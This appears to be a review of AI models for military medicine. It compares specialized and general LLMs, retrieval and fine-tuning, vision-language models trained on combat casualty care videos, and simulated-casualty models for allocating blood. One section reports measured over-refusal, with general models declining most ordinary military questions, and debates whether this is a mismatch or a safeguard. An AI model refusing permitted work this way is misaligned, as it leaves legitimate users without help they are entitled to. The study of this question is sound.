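This assumes that each answer was either right or wrong. For GPT-5 at medium effort in combat medicine, s is 0.196. Each question was asked twice, so n is effectively between 446 and 892, which gives an error rate between about 3% and 6%. EdgeRunner's error rate at high effort would then be between 4% and 8%. On the general test, GPT-5's error rate is about 40%, and EdgeRunner beats it by about two percentage points at medium effort. These error rates are too high for either model to be a medic's only source or a reliable reference on military matters in general.

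The company also ran the comparison on its own private tests, although it lets US service members and civil servants request an audit. The main results don't include a military score for gpt-oss-20b before fine-tuning, so the gain from fine-tuning is unknown. The fine-tuned model seems to have lost little general ability, since it did significantly worse than gpt-oss-20b in only one of 18 general comparisons, about what chance alone would produce.

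### Have general models closed the gap?

On SALUTE, the best general model already outperformed the specialized one. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and its successors are probably better, but neither team tested them. The remaining reasons to use small specialized models are mostly practical. A medic without a connection can't use a model that runs only in a data center, and an army may not want to send its data to one.

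General models that can run offline are also weaker. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine leading models on military decisions and found that closed models, which outsiders can't download, consistently did better than open ones. For a field unit, the relevant comparison is therefore between specialized and general small models, where SALUTE found a clear benefit from specialization.

### Fine-tuning or retrieval

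Fine-tuning changes a model's internal parameters. The main alternative, retrieval, leaves them unchanged. A search system finds relevant passages in a chosen set of documents and adds them to the user's question, so the model can use facts it never learned. Johansson and Riihonen describe retrieval as often cheaper and more adaptable than retraining.

Park and colleagues compared the two on the SALUTE questions. For retrieval, they gave Qwen3-8B the three most relevant passages for each question.

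| Model | Open-ended | Multiple choice | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55.2 | 77.3 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B with retrieval | 60.4 | 80.9 | 3.94 |
| Salute-LLM | 64.5 | 86.0 | 0.37 |

Retrieval closed a little over half of the gap on open-ended questions and about 40% of it on multiple-choice questions. But the researchers had removed every passage used to write the test from the search index. This was fair to Salute-LLM, which hadn't trained on those passages either, but it took away retrieval's main advantage, since a unit using retrieval would normally keep the relevant manual in the index. The comparison also omits the obvious combination of Salute-LLM with retrieval.

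Retrieval is better suited than fine-tuning to rules that change. When a new edition of the TCCC guidelines comes out, someone can replace the old document in the index the same day, and the user can check the passage behind an answer. A fine-tuned model may keep giving the old advice until its developers retrain it. Fine-tuning is better suited to skills that aren't written down in any one passage, such as reading shorthand or, in *TC3-VLM*, interpreting video of battlefield care.

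Retrieval can also fail because of vocabulary. If the index includes a civilian medical textbook, a search for "expectant" may return a chapter on pregnancy that supports the wrong reading. Limiting the index to military sources would prevent most such errors.

### The University of Pittsburgh's offline assistant

The closest real example in medicine is Field Care GPT, a University of Pittsburgh chatbot for combat care that runs offline on a laptop. Tran, one of its inventors, presented early results in August 2026. Six experts judged its answers to 14 questions on injuries such as burns, crush injuries and penetrating wounds. On average, they found 95.2% of the answers acceptable, above the 90% the project's stakeholders had asked for. The average response took 48 seconds.

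Six experts each judged the answers to 14 questions, so 95.2% means they accepted 80 of 84. The reported standard deviation of 7.4% is possible only if four experts accepted every answer and the other two rejected two each. Those two objected to wording and to the order of the recommendations.

This is encouraging, but 14 questions are too few to show that the assistant is safe. Even if one answer in ten were unacceptable, a set of 14 would contain no unacceptable answers about 23% of the time. Meanwhile, a Pentagon red-teaming exercise had found more than 800 potential problems with language models in military medicine. Tran's team has started a larger study with 200 questions and has tried the assistant at two training courses for law enforcement officers.

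The pilot also can't show whether retrieval or fine-tuning works better. Tran says the assistant was "trained on" 29 military medical texts, which could describe either method, and the pilot had no other model for comparison. Giving the same 14 questions to the underlying general model, with and without the 29 texts, would show how much the texts helped.

### Knowing the rules of war

A model can also understand every word of a question and still apply the wrong rule. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general models know the military's own rules. Its 519 multiple-choice questions, written with help from language models, are based on American documents on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics.

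The models had no military fine-tuning, and their accuracy ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. They did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees. Johns and colleagues see critical gaps in these results and consider general models not ready for military decision support without further controls.

The high scores may partly reflect easy questions. One published question is about an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians. One option forbids the attack whatever its military value, another allows it without restriction, and the third allows it if the harm isn't excessive and the unit takes precautions. A sensible reader could pick the third without having studied the law of war. Knowing that harm must not be excessive is also much easier than judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

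### How often models refuse military questions

General models can also decline to answer, though they rarely did on ARMOR. The highest refusal rate was 1.7%, or nine questions, and most models refused none. These figures may be too high, because Johns and colleagues counted any reply that didn't match one of the three options as a refusal. They suspect that words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" triggered some models' safety filters. If so, those refusals came from a wrong default reading of the words, since the questions were about when force is lawful.

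The results were very different in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which used 221 questions written by US Army veterans. The questions were meant to be realistic and common, but the veterans also chose ones that a model was likely to refuse. The table shows EdgeRunner 20B and some of the 31 general models tested. The last column covers evasive answers, blank replies and statements that the model lacked the information.

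| Model | Answered | Refused | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 7.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.5% | 87.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 3.0% | 96.7% | 0.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0.0% |

Newer models did not always refuse less often, as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 show. EdgeRunner, a version of gpt-oss-20b fine-tuned on 1.6 million military records, refused at almost the same rate as the original model, so learning military facts evidently doesn't change a model's rules about which questions to answer.

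The choice of questions affects the results more than the choice of model. GPT-5 Mini answered 94.3% of the ARMOR questions correctly but refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions. Johns and colleagues had screened their questions to avoid violence, while the veterans had looked for questions that would cause trouble. The refusal rate for a soldier's ordinary questions probably lies between the rates in these two tests, but neither test measures it.

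There is no separate refusal rate for questions about weapons injuries, but indirect evidence suggests models usually answer them. EdgeRunner 20B refused nearly all the veterans' questions, yet its estimated error rate in combat medicine was below 10%. A refusal would normally count as an error, so the model can't have refused many of the medical questions. The experts who reviewed Field Care GPT's answers on wounds and burns objected to wording and order, not to refusals.

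### Mismatch or safeguard?

FitzGerald and colleagues see these refusals as a mismatch between the models and their users. Military work is inherently violent, they argue, and soldiers need to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. A refusal in an emergency can cost time that a casualty doesn't have. On this view, refusals are a concept shift: the right response to a member of the public is the wrong response to a soldier. (The company sells military models, so it benefits if buyers consider general ones unusable.)

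The refusals can also be seen as a safeguard working as intended. General models are open to the public, and a soldier and someone planning an attack could ask the same question about how a bomb works. If the model can't distinguish between them, it may be reasonable to refuse some legitimate questions to avoid helping the attacker. A soldier can also look up the answer in a manual, though perhaps not quickly enough.

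Even FitzGerald and colleagues would keep many safety behaviors in military models, and they want strong security around any model that is good at providing military information. The two views therefore differ more about who can use the model than about which answers are dangerous. The case for refusing is strongest for a public chatbot and weaker for a system that only verified medics can open. Measuring refusals separately for medical, weapons and tactical questions would show how much of the problem affects medics.

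## Image and video models tested on battlefield care

A photograph of a casualty rarely shows which medical rules apply. TCCC and civilian first aid sometimes call for opposite actions on the same patient. Because of this concept shift, a model can identify the wound and equipment correctly and still recommend the wrong treatment.

### Three conflicts between TCCC and civilian guidance

An open chest wound can let air into the chest, and trapped air can compress the lungs and heart (tension pneumothorax). Under the 2026 *Tactical Combat Casualty Care (TCCC) Guidelines*, the rescuer immediately covers the wound with a vented seal, which lets air out, or with a non-vented seal if no vented one is available. The rescuer then watches for trapped air and releases it by lifting the seal ("burping" it) or with a needle. The American Heart Association (2024) considers it reasonable for a civilian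 first aider to leave the wound open, cover it with gauze or use a vented seal. *Major Wound Care*, a civilian first-aid guide, rules out airtight dressings. A rescuer who has only a non-vented seal should use it under TCCC but not under the civilian guide.

Civilian and military advice on tourniquets also conflicts. According to the American Red Cross's *How to apply a tourniquet*, only a medical professional should loosen or remove one. Under TCCC rules, rescuers should replace it with a dressing within two hours if the casualty isn't in shock, someone can watch the wound and the limb isn't amputated. *Standardizing Tourniquet Reassessment and Conversion Across TCCC Tiers* (2026) traces the latest version of this rule to the war in Ukraine, where troops often applied tourniquets unnecessarily and slow evacuation left them on long enough to cause harm. Troops without medical training may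 now replace a tourniquet in the first two hours. If a soldier's friend has had one on for 90 minutes, the soldier should leave it on according to the Red Cross, but TCCC rules can call for replacing it.

The third conflict concerns CPR. *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025 First Aid* (Djärv, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tells first aiders to continue CPR until professional help takes over. TCCC tells battlefield rescuers not to attempt it on blast or gunshot casualties with no pulse, breathing or other signs of life. If the casualty has a torso injury or several injuries, the medic first puts a needle into each side of the chest in case trapped air is the cause.

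Guidance for civilian professionals is closer to TCCC on this point. The *Prehospital Trauma Compendium* (2025), a joint statement by American emergency physicians and trauma surgeons, puts chest compressions after treatments such as stopping bleeding, but warns against ending resuscitation solely because of how the injury happened. TCCC permits CPR during evacuation if the casualty will soon reach a surgeon, so the correct answer can change once evacuation begins.

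A model that had learned civilian first aid could answer all three questions correctly on a civilian exam and get all three wrong on a TCCC exam with the same pictures. Each answer can be right in its own setting. The American Heart Association expects members of tactical teams to follow their own protocols. In *Historical Revisions of TCCC Guidelines*, the TCCC committee lists reasons evidence from civilian ambulances may not apply in combat, including medics' training, the equipment they can carry, the injuries they see and the time it takes to reach a hospital. A model therefore needs to know both the TCCC rule and when it applies.

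### How TC3-VLM was trained

*TC3-VLM*, published in August 2026 by a team from Duke University and the Korea Military Academy, describes an attempt to teach these rules to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The team collected 374 public TCCC videos, about 52 hours of mostly instructional footage, and cut the longer ones into overlapping six-minute clips. A language model wrote questions and answers from the narration, and a vision-language model wrote more from the images. After filtering, 7,585 question–answer pairs remained.

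The team assigned whole videos to training (261), validation (56) or testing (57). Neighboring clips share two minutes of footage, so dividing the clips at random would have put some of the same footage in both the training and test sets. The test set had 1,201 questions.

The team adapted three general models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A neural network stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number in them. LoRA leaves the original matrix W alone and adds a correction made from two much thinner matrices, B and A:

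New W = W + (α/r) × B × A

Suppose W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank r of 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so training adjusts about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the number in W. The correction still applies to all of W, but it can change W in only 16 independent directions. α sets the strength of the correction. The best version of TC3-VLM used an α of 64, so the product of B and A was multiplied by 4 (64/16).

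LoRA suits small datasets because it trains fewer parameters and the model keeps its general knowledge. The correction is also a small, separate file, so a hospital and a field unit with different rules could, in principle, use the same base model with different corrections.

### Gains by model size

Two language models graded each answer from 1 to 5 on medical accuracy, adherence to protocol, completeness, actionability (whether a medic could act on it) and safety. The table gives the average of all five grades. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

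| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 3.24 | 3.66 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3.62 | 4.37 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (TC3-VLM) | 4.03 | 4.58 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 4.36 | not done | |

Fine-tuning helped at every model size. The fine-tuned 2B model scored about the same as the original 7B model, and the fine-tuned 7B model matched the general 72B model. TC3-VLM beat the 72B model by 0.22 points.

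TC3-VLM's lead was smaller on the measures that matter most, at 0.12 points for medical accuracy and 0.17 for safety, compared with 0.45 for completeness. Its main advantage was therefore in giving fuller answers. The 72B model also belongs to an older generation than the 8B model that became TC3-VLM, so the comparison involves more than specialization and size. The team didn't test a leading closed model, although it used one, Claude Opus 4.8, to look for errors in the answers.

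The team compared training on questions from the images, questions from the narration, and both, while keeping the rest of the training the same. For the 7B and 8B models, the judges preferred the answers produced after training on image questions alone, but measures of similarity to the reference answers were lowest with that training and highest with both kinds of question. For the 2B model, training on both kinds did best on every measure.

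The team concludes that visual training is the main source of the gains. But different models wrote the two sets of questions, so the ablation also changed the writing style. A cleaner test would keep the image questions and train a second model on them with the images removed or swapped. If that model did almost as well, the gains would come mostly from the text.

### Which errors fine-tuning corrected

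Claude Opus 4.8 checked 149 of the original model's answers against the video frames and TCCC doctrine. It found errors in 41 (28%), then checked whether the fine-tuned model had corrected each one. The team reports that all 41 errors were then verified against the same sources.

| Error in the original answer | Number | Corrected | Partly corrected | Not corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected a valid question or procedure | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
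| Described something not in the video | 12 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Gave a related but wrong explanation | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Too vague | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Applied a civilian rule | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 41 | 20 | 7 | 14 |

In one rejection, the original model's answer was that "burping" a chest seal is not a real technique, although TCCC recommends it. The fine-tuned model's answer covered how to recognize a badly placed seal. In a civilian-rule error, the original model's next step after relieving trapped air in the chest was to take the patient to hospital. The fine-tuned model's next step was to check the casualty's breathing and circulation, which is more useful when evacuation may be hours away.

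Fine-tuning was good at stopping mistaken rejections, which account for half of the 20 full corrections. It fully corrected only 10 of the other 29 errors. It also corrected just one of the four civilian-rule errors, the kind that a TCCC model most needs to avoid. Four cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and they don't show that fine-tuning solves the conflict between civilian and TCCC rules. Civilian-rule errors occurred in under 3% of the answers, which suggests that the conflict was a minor cause of errors in this test.

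More importantly, the analysis tracked only the 41 wrong answers and didn't count new errors among the 108 that had been acceptable. Twenty new errors there would have canceled out the 20 full corrections. To support its claim that fine-tuning reduces safety-relevant errors, the paper would need to count all errors before and after fine-tuning.

One of the paper's successes was an answer that was out of date by the time the paper came out. The original model objected to placing a fentanyl lozenge inside the cheek for pain, while the fine-tuned model explained how to do it. The January 2024 edition of the *Tactical Combat Casualty Care (TCCC) Guidelines* recommends the lozenge for some casualties. The May 2026 edition, published three months before the paper, omits it and lists ketamine or a related drug for casualties who can't keep fighting. The team's choice of edition is understandable,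 since the Joint Trauma System's *CPG Index* still listed the 2024 guidelines alongside other documents from July 2026.

### Models wrote the questions and graded the answers

Language models did most of the work of building and scoring the TC3-VLM test, and several were related to the models being tested.

| Task | Model |
|---|---|
| Write questions from narration | Llama-3.1-405B |
| Write questions from images | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
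| Answer the questions | Four Qwen models |
| Grade the answers | Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-72B |
| Look for errors | Claude Opus 4.8 |

This arrangement can reward a model for repeating a mistake. Suppose Qwen2.5-VL-72B mistakes wound packing for applying a tourniquet when it writes a test question. If it makes the same mistake on similar training videos, the fine-tuned model learns to call wound packing a tourniquet, and its wrong answer on the test matches the wrong reference answer. Both graders are text-only models, so neither could check the answer against the video.

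The team's next study suggests that such mistakes are common. Kim, Chng and colleagues (2026), in *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care*, had Qwen2.5-VL-72B write question-and-answer pairs directly from 288 scenes in which the treatment was clearly visible. Five language models judged that only 72% to 78% of the pairs concerned the right treatment and had an answer that doctrine supported. The failures came mainly from misidentifying the treatment. When the question named the right one, the answer was usually sound. TC3-VLM used longer clips and filtered its questions, so its error rate may differ.

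BERTScore, which measures how closely an answer resembles the reference in wording and meaning, is a poor check on the graders. The original 2B model had a higher BERTScore (0.888) than the original 8B model (0.857) and the 72B model (0.876), although the graders had scored it far below both. The metric seems to favor answers written in the style of the reference. The two graders also disagreed most about the original 8B model, by an average of 0.77 points per answer, which is more than the 0.56 points that the model gained from fine-tuning. Random disagreements would mostly cancel out over 1,201 questions, but if one grader consistently scored higher than the other, the gain would depend on whose scores the team used.

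Two clinicians provide the most independent evidence. They compared answers from the 7B model before and after fine-tuning on 40 questions, without knowing which was which. The percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Preferred fine-tuned | Preferred original | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A | 21 | 13 | 6 |
| Clinician B | 31 | 6 | 3 |

Clinician A's preference could be due to chance, but Clinician B's almost certainly isn't, so the fine-tuned 7B model is probably better on questions like these. The clinicians didn't compare versions of the 8B model, because the original's long answers might have identified it. The only evidence for the main model's lead over the 72B model is therefore scores from software.

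The videos also limit the results, because most are clean, well-framed lessons, whereas a helmet camera in combat would record darkness, smoke, shaking and hands blocking the wound. TC3-VLM also processes at most 28 frames per clip, or about one every ten seconds in a clip of average length, so it can miss a brief step. The team presents it as a training and reference aid and does not claim that it is ready to guide treatment.

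### TC3-VQA's quoted answers

Kim and colleagues tried to avoid some of these problems in TC3-VQA, a dataset released in October 2026. It has 1,860 questions about 581 short scenes from 190 public videos. Most ask which treatment the frames show, what doctrine recommends, what to do next or how to carry out the treatment. The other 150 cannot be answered from the frames.

The team identified the treatment and wrote the answer in separate steps. Qwen2.5-VL-72B first labeled each scene, and a second model reviewed the label without seeing Qwen's reasoning. Of the 1,515 scenes that Qwen had labeled with medium or high confidence, the second model found the treatment clearly visible in 336, partly visible in 470 and not visible in 709. The team dropped those 709 scenes. It later had six models classify the remaining scenes and kept those where at least three agreed with the label.

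The reference answers to the doctrine, next-step and how-to questions come from passages of doctrine. For each answer, the dataset records the document and the exact position of the passage's first and last characters, and a program checks that the quotation matches. This prevents a model from inventing a rule. It also makes updating easier, because a user can find every answer that cites an old edition. Updates will be necessary because the TCCC guidelines in the dataset date from 2021 and 2024. About half of the answers come from an Army manual published in March 2026.

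An exact quotation can still be a bad answer. Two physicians rated a sample, and one called 59% of the next-step answers fully correct while the other called 92% fully correct. They usually objected that the quoted passage left out necessary context. For example, "replace the tourniquet with a dressing" would be dangerous without the condition that the casualty isn't in shock.

The dataset also doesn't directly test the conflict between military and civilian rules. One way to do so would be to show a model the same chest wound twice, describing the rescuer once as a civilian and once as a medic following TCCC. The model would pass only if it changed its answer.

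### What the physicians' ratings mean for a test

The ratings cover 88 scenes in the released dataset. Both physicians accepted the treatment label in 82% of the clearly visible scenes but only 44% of the partly visible ones. The full dataset has 245 clearly visible and 186 partly visible scenes with an identifiable treatment. At those rates, both physicians would accept about 283 of the 431 labels, or 66%.

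Most of the rejected labels were unclear rather than plainly wrong. Each physician rated 69% of the labels correct, 20% to 23% unclear and 8% to 10% wrong. The unclear scenes often showed similar devices or neighboring steps of a procedure. But a test needs one right answer, and a model that sensibly declined to name the treatment in an unclear scene would lose a point.

This makes high scores hard to interpret. Qwen2-VL-7B matched 85% of the labels, well above the share that either physician called correct. This doesn't show that it recognizes treatments better than physicians do, because a physician who found a scene unclear might still have picked the same label from a list of options. The model may also share some tendencies with the related Qwen models that helped choose the labels. The six-model vote removed 112 scenes on which models tended to disagree, which probably made the test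 easier.

Anyone using TC3-VQA should therefore report results for clearly visible and partly visible scenes separately, and treat a difference of a few points between models as weak evidence that one is better. The safest subset to use is the 58 scenes whose labels both physicians accepted, although a score of 80% on 58 scenes has a margin of error of about 10 points.

The ratings also show that an automated check can add little. Three vision-language models reviewed the next-step answers by majority vote. They accepted 48 of the 49 answers that both physicians had accepted, but also 35 of the 38 that at least one physician had criticized. Two medical students were also lenient, accepting 93% and 94% of the treatment labels. Checking a test of battlefield medicine evidently takes experienced clinicians, who are much harder to find than models.

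### Questions a model should decline

A photograph of a tourniquet doesn't show how much blood the casualty has lost, but a model may give a figure if asked. TC3-VQA includes unanswerable questions to test for this. One is about how many full turns the medic gave a tourniquet's tightening rod, when the frames show the tourniquet but not the number of turns.

Kim and colleagues tested five general models. The doctrine column gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions whose wrong options came from doctrine on the same treatment.

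| Model | Named the treatment | Doctrine | Declined unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85% | 86% | 26% |
| InternVL3-8B | 84% | 85% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81% | 87% | 83% |
| InternVL3-38B | 74% | 91% | 93% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 67% | 70% | 93% |

Qwen2-VL-7B was the best at naming treatments but answered about three-quarters of the questions it should have declined. Kim and colleagues describe a trade-off between naming treatments and declining such questions, but it is avoidable, since InternVL3-8B did well at both.

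These questions would be a useful test for TC3-VLM, which wasn't among the five models. Its fine-tuning mostly corrected mistaken rejections, and a model trained to reject fewer questions may also answer more that it should decline. Both datasets draw on public TCCC videos, so the team would first have to remove any scenes that TC3-VLM was trained on.

The doctrine scores also look much worse when models have to write their own answers. Those answers covered only 23% to 29% of the sentences in the reference answers, and 52% to 59% of what the models wrote had no support in either the reference answer or the cited passage. The comparison software can miss valid paraphrases, so the true figures are probably better. Even so, recognizing the right rule in a list is easier than recalling it, so multiple-choice tests of military language models may also overstate what the models can recall.

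The questions about naming treatments depend on the images. When Kim and colleagues replaced the frames with frames of a different treatment, the accuracy of four of the five models fell to between 4% and 14%, below the 20% expected from guessing. Phi-3.5-Vision still scored 33%, so it was partly relying on the text. Doctrine questions depend less on the images, because more than a third are about guidance that applies to any scene of the same treatment.

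### Recognizing unseen procedures from basic movements

Another approach is to teach a model movements that many procedures share, such as tightening a strap or inserting a tube. These movements mean the same thing in civilian and military care, so concept shift is less of a problem. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of AI Action Recognition Models for Combat Casualty Care*, Zhuo, VanVoorst and colleagues trained four models on 220 videos of five emergency procedures, then tested them on 2,890 videos of 50 procedures, filmed from the medic's viewpoint.

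Their 2026 poster gives the share of actions each model recognized, counting only actions that occur in both collections. It reports results for six groups of procedures.

| Procedure | MViTv2 | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3.5 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretcher or sled transport | 53% | 11% | 10% | 15% |
| Leg traction device | 49% | 8% | 2% | 12% |
| Rescue breathing | 0% | 0% | 4% | 61% |
| Object stuck in the body | 0% | 0% | 38% | 15% |
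| Tourniquets | 30% | 5% | 10% | 36% |
| Eye washing and shields | 0% | 19% | 25% | 32% |

Zhuo and colleagues emphasize the highest score, 61%, and conclude that developers don't need videos of every procedure, but the rest of the table is less encouraging. No model was best on every procedure, and MViTv2 recognized about half of the actions in stretcher transport but none in rescue breathing. A medic couldn't know in advance which model to trust. For tourniquets, the most important item in the table for combat medicine, the best model missed nearly two-thirds of the actions.

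Some of the figures may also come from very small samples. The 15% and 38% for objects stuck in the body would match two and five correct answers out of 13. The poster doesn't give a score for guessing or for a model trained on all 50 procedures, so readers can't tell how much the shortage of training videos lowered accuracy.

The wound-outlining models transferred much better, although the correct answers were visible in the image in both tasks. An answer that stays the same across populations is therefore not enough for a model to transfer well. The edge of a wound looks broadly similar from one patient to the next, whereas the same hand movement can look quite different with another device, on another part of the body or from another camera angle. Five procedures probably don't cover enough of that variety. Zhuo and colleagues could check this by adding training procedures a few at a time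 and measuring how quickly recognition of the remaining ones improves.

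## Training on simulated casualties when real records are scarce

Researchers can film actors to get more videos of tourniquets, but they can't make people bleed to learn how pulse and blood pressure change. A US Army research group at Fort Detrick, Maryland, has therefore trained AI on casualties simulated with equations. The same group used data from real patients to build APPRAISE, a tool that estimates a casualty's risk of hemorrhage.

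### Why military records are scarce

When a deployed service member is injured, staff write the clinical details on a paper form and later type more into an electronic record, according to Donham's *Data Desert* (2023). Donham wants sensors to collect this information automatically, but privacy rules, military secrecy and limited bandwidth make that difficult.

The American trauma registry also omits many of the most important cases. *An analysis of casualties presenting to military emergency departments* describes the registry as covering people admitted to a fixed hospital or a forward surgical team. But GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Decision Support System Aims to Improve Battlefield Triage* reports that more than 90% of service members who die of uncontrolled bleeding die before reaching a medical facility.

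Donham's figure of 0.017 gigabytes for 15 years of registry data comes from a personal communication. The essay contrasts it with the 150 gigabytes of ImageNet, a collection of 10 million labeled pictures. That is about 120 bytes per patient and 15,000 per picture. But each patient supplies at least one outcome, just as each picture supplies one label. Most of a picture's bytes describe background and texture, while a registry entry is already a summary. The number of patients who had the outcome is a better guide than file size to how much a model can learn from a table.

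Peng, Siddiqui and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning for hemorrhagic trauma care*, list a model built from 22,158 patients in the same registry. It predicted who would need a massive transfusion with an AUROC of 0.984. At 120 bytes each, those patients would take up less than 3 megabytes. (The model's inputs included laboratory results and a full injury score, which a medic in the field wouldn't have.)

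The more serious shortage is of records with vital signs measured repeatedly before and after a transfusion, which are needed to predict how a casualty will respond to blood. The Fort Detrick group had no suitable records from real casualties. Even perfect records would not show how a patient would have done with a different treatment.

### From equations to simulated casualties

In *AI algorithm for personalized resource allocation and treatment of hemorrhage casualties*, Jin, Frock and colleagues (2024) simulated casualties with 74 equations that track fluid in the blood vessels, gases in the lungs and tissues, and the reflexes that regulate them. The equations calculate pulse, blood pressure and oxygen levels over time from the rates of bleeding, transfusion and breathing. They have 74 adjustable parameters, and each set of values represents one person.

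The team randomly generated 50,000 sets of parameter values, varying each parameter by up to 70% from its standard value, and discarded nearly all of them.

| Requirement | Simulated people left |
|---|---|
| None | 50,000 |
| Normal pulse and blood pressure before injury | 1,333 |
| Plausible vital signs in five severe bleeding scenarios | 321 |
| Abnormal vital signs when transfusion is due | 161 |

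One more was dropped at random, which left 160 in five groups of 32. Each casualty bleeds for 5 to 15 minutes and loses 0.75 to 2 liters before a tourniquet stops the bleeding completely. Treatment starts 10 to 15 minutes later, with four options for the next hour: no fluid, one unit (0.55 liters) in the first half hour, one unit in the second half hour, or two units. Running all four options for each casualty produced 640 simulated hours.

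A neural network then learned to predict the results. It takes ten minutes of pulse and systolic blood pressure from before the transfusion and predicts the next minute's values. It uses those predictions as inputs to predict the following minute, and repeats this until the predictions cover an hour.

The team trained each version of the network on three groups, used a fourth to choose its settings and tested it on the fifth. The average test error was 4.3 beats per minute for pulse and 2.9 mmHg for blood pressure. The paper's discussion gives the blood pressure error as 4.1 mmHg instead. But by the end of the hour, some individual pulse predictions were more than 20 beats per minute too high or too low.

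Each version trained on only 96 simulated casualties. The simulated dataset had fewer people than APPRAISE's real one, although the group's leader, Jaques Reifman, told GovCIO Media & Research that simulation allows training on much larger datasets.

### Sharing out limited blood

Jin and colleagues compared the network with a simplified version of the military's transfusion guideline, the Vampire Program. Under the guideline, a casualty gets a unit if the pulse is above 100 or systolic pressure is below 100, and another half an hour later if either is still true. The AI method predicts the smallest amount of fluid that would return each casualty to the normal range. Casualties predicted to need one unit are treated first, then those predicted to need two. Those predicted to remain outside the normal range even after two units get none.

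The table shows how many of 32 casualties had normal readings at the end. The "best possible" column shows the result when the equations themselves are used to choose the treatment.

| Units available | Best possible | Neural network | Guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| 32 | 31.4 | 28.4 | 22.2 |
| 42 | 31.4 | 28.4 | 29.2 |

The network gained its advantage by not giving blood to casualties who would recover without it. When blood was plentiful, the guideline did slightly better. The paper's headline result of up to 46% more casualties restored comes from groups of four sharing two units of blood, where results varied widely. For groups of 32, the largest gain was 37%.

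*A reinforcement learning algorithm to optimize resource utilization in combat casualty care* (Subramaniyan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) later tried a method that learns from rewards for good outcomes and penalties for using fluid. The study again simulated 160 casualties, but extended treatment to 90 minutes and added a second, brief bleed. Averaged over different group sizes and blood supplies, the new method restored 2.3 times as many casualties as the guideline. Its choices matched the best possible treatment 58% of the time. With ample blood, however, it restored 23 of 32 casualties, compared with 25 for the guideline.

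With 32 units for 32 casualties, the AI restored about six more casualties than the guideline in the first study and eight more in the second. The guideline restored 22 casualties in the first study and only four in the second, so a similar lead produced a much larger ratio. The larger ratio therefore doesn't mean that the second method was much better. About 12 casualties in the first study needed no fluid, while everyone in the second needed at least one unit.

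The guideline is also a weak baseline, because it was not designed for shortages. A medic with 24 units for 32 casualties would ration the units.

Subramaniyan and colleagues acknowledge that counting deaths would be better than counting normal readings, because casualties who need little blood are more likely to survive without any. Their method treats those casualties first. It also gave no blood to 23% of the casualties who needed exactly three units, because their vital signs resembled those of casualties whose readings three units couldn't return to normal.

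### The gap between equations and soldiers

In both studies, the same equations generated the training and test casualties, so a good score shows that the AI can reproduce those equations. Simulation avoids the mismatch between civilian training data and military patients, but it introduces another between simulated casualties and real ones.

Experiments on pigs suggest that this gap is large for pulse. *A model to simulate human cardio-respiratory responses to different fluid resuscitation treatments* (Kurian, Jin and colleagues, 2025) extended the equations to cover six fluids and compared the equations' predictions with three sets of experiments. The average error was 6.9 mmHg for mean blood pressure but 44.5 beats per minute for pulse, about ten times the network's error in reproducing the equations. Kurian and colleagues suggest that one cause is pain and distress, which the equations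 leave out, though wounded soldiers experience a great deal of both. Errors in people could be larger or smaller than in pigs.

An error of that size could change who gets blood, since a pulse of 100 is one of the thresholds. Subramaniyan and colleagues found that their results held up when they added random errors to the vital signs, but those errors had a standard deviation of only three beats per minute or 3 mmHg. The added errors represented inaccuracy in the monitor, so the test doesn't show whether the results would hold up if the equations were inaccurate.

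The error could also cause false alarms. Jin and colleagues proposed using the network to detect internal bleeding that a tourniquet can't stop. If a casualty's vital signs turn out worse than predicted, the system flags possible hidden bleeding. It correctly classified 94% of simulated cases without such bleeding and 92% of those with it. In a real casualty, pain could raise the pulse 40 beats per minute above the prediction, which the system could misclassify as a hemorrhage.

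The equations fit some other data better. *A model to simulate human cardio-respiratory responses to airway obstruction* (Jin, Kurian and colleagues, 2025) reports an average pulse error of 9.8 beats per minute across human and pig studies, but most of those studies changed the subjects' breathing or oxygen supply rather than making them bleed. Another extension covers ketamine, which matters because more than 70% of injured American service members received pain medication before or during evacuation, according to *A model to simulate human cardio-respiratory responses to ketamine analgesia*. Neither study of blood allocation included these extensions.

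The choice of simulated people can also create a population shift. The first study excluded anyone with a pulse of 60 or below before injury, though slow resting pulses are common in very fit people, as the soccer players' ECGs showed. The second lowered the limit to 50 but still had few casualties with a pulse below 70 and systolic pressure below 120, readings that fit young soldiers often have at rest. There were few because many simulated people in that range developed impossible readings when they bled heavily.

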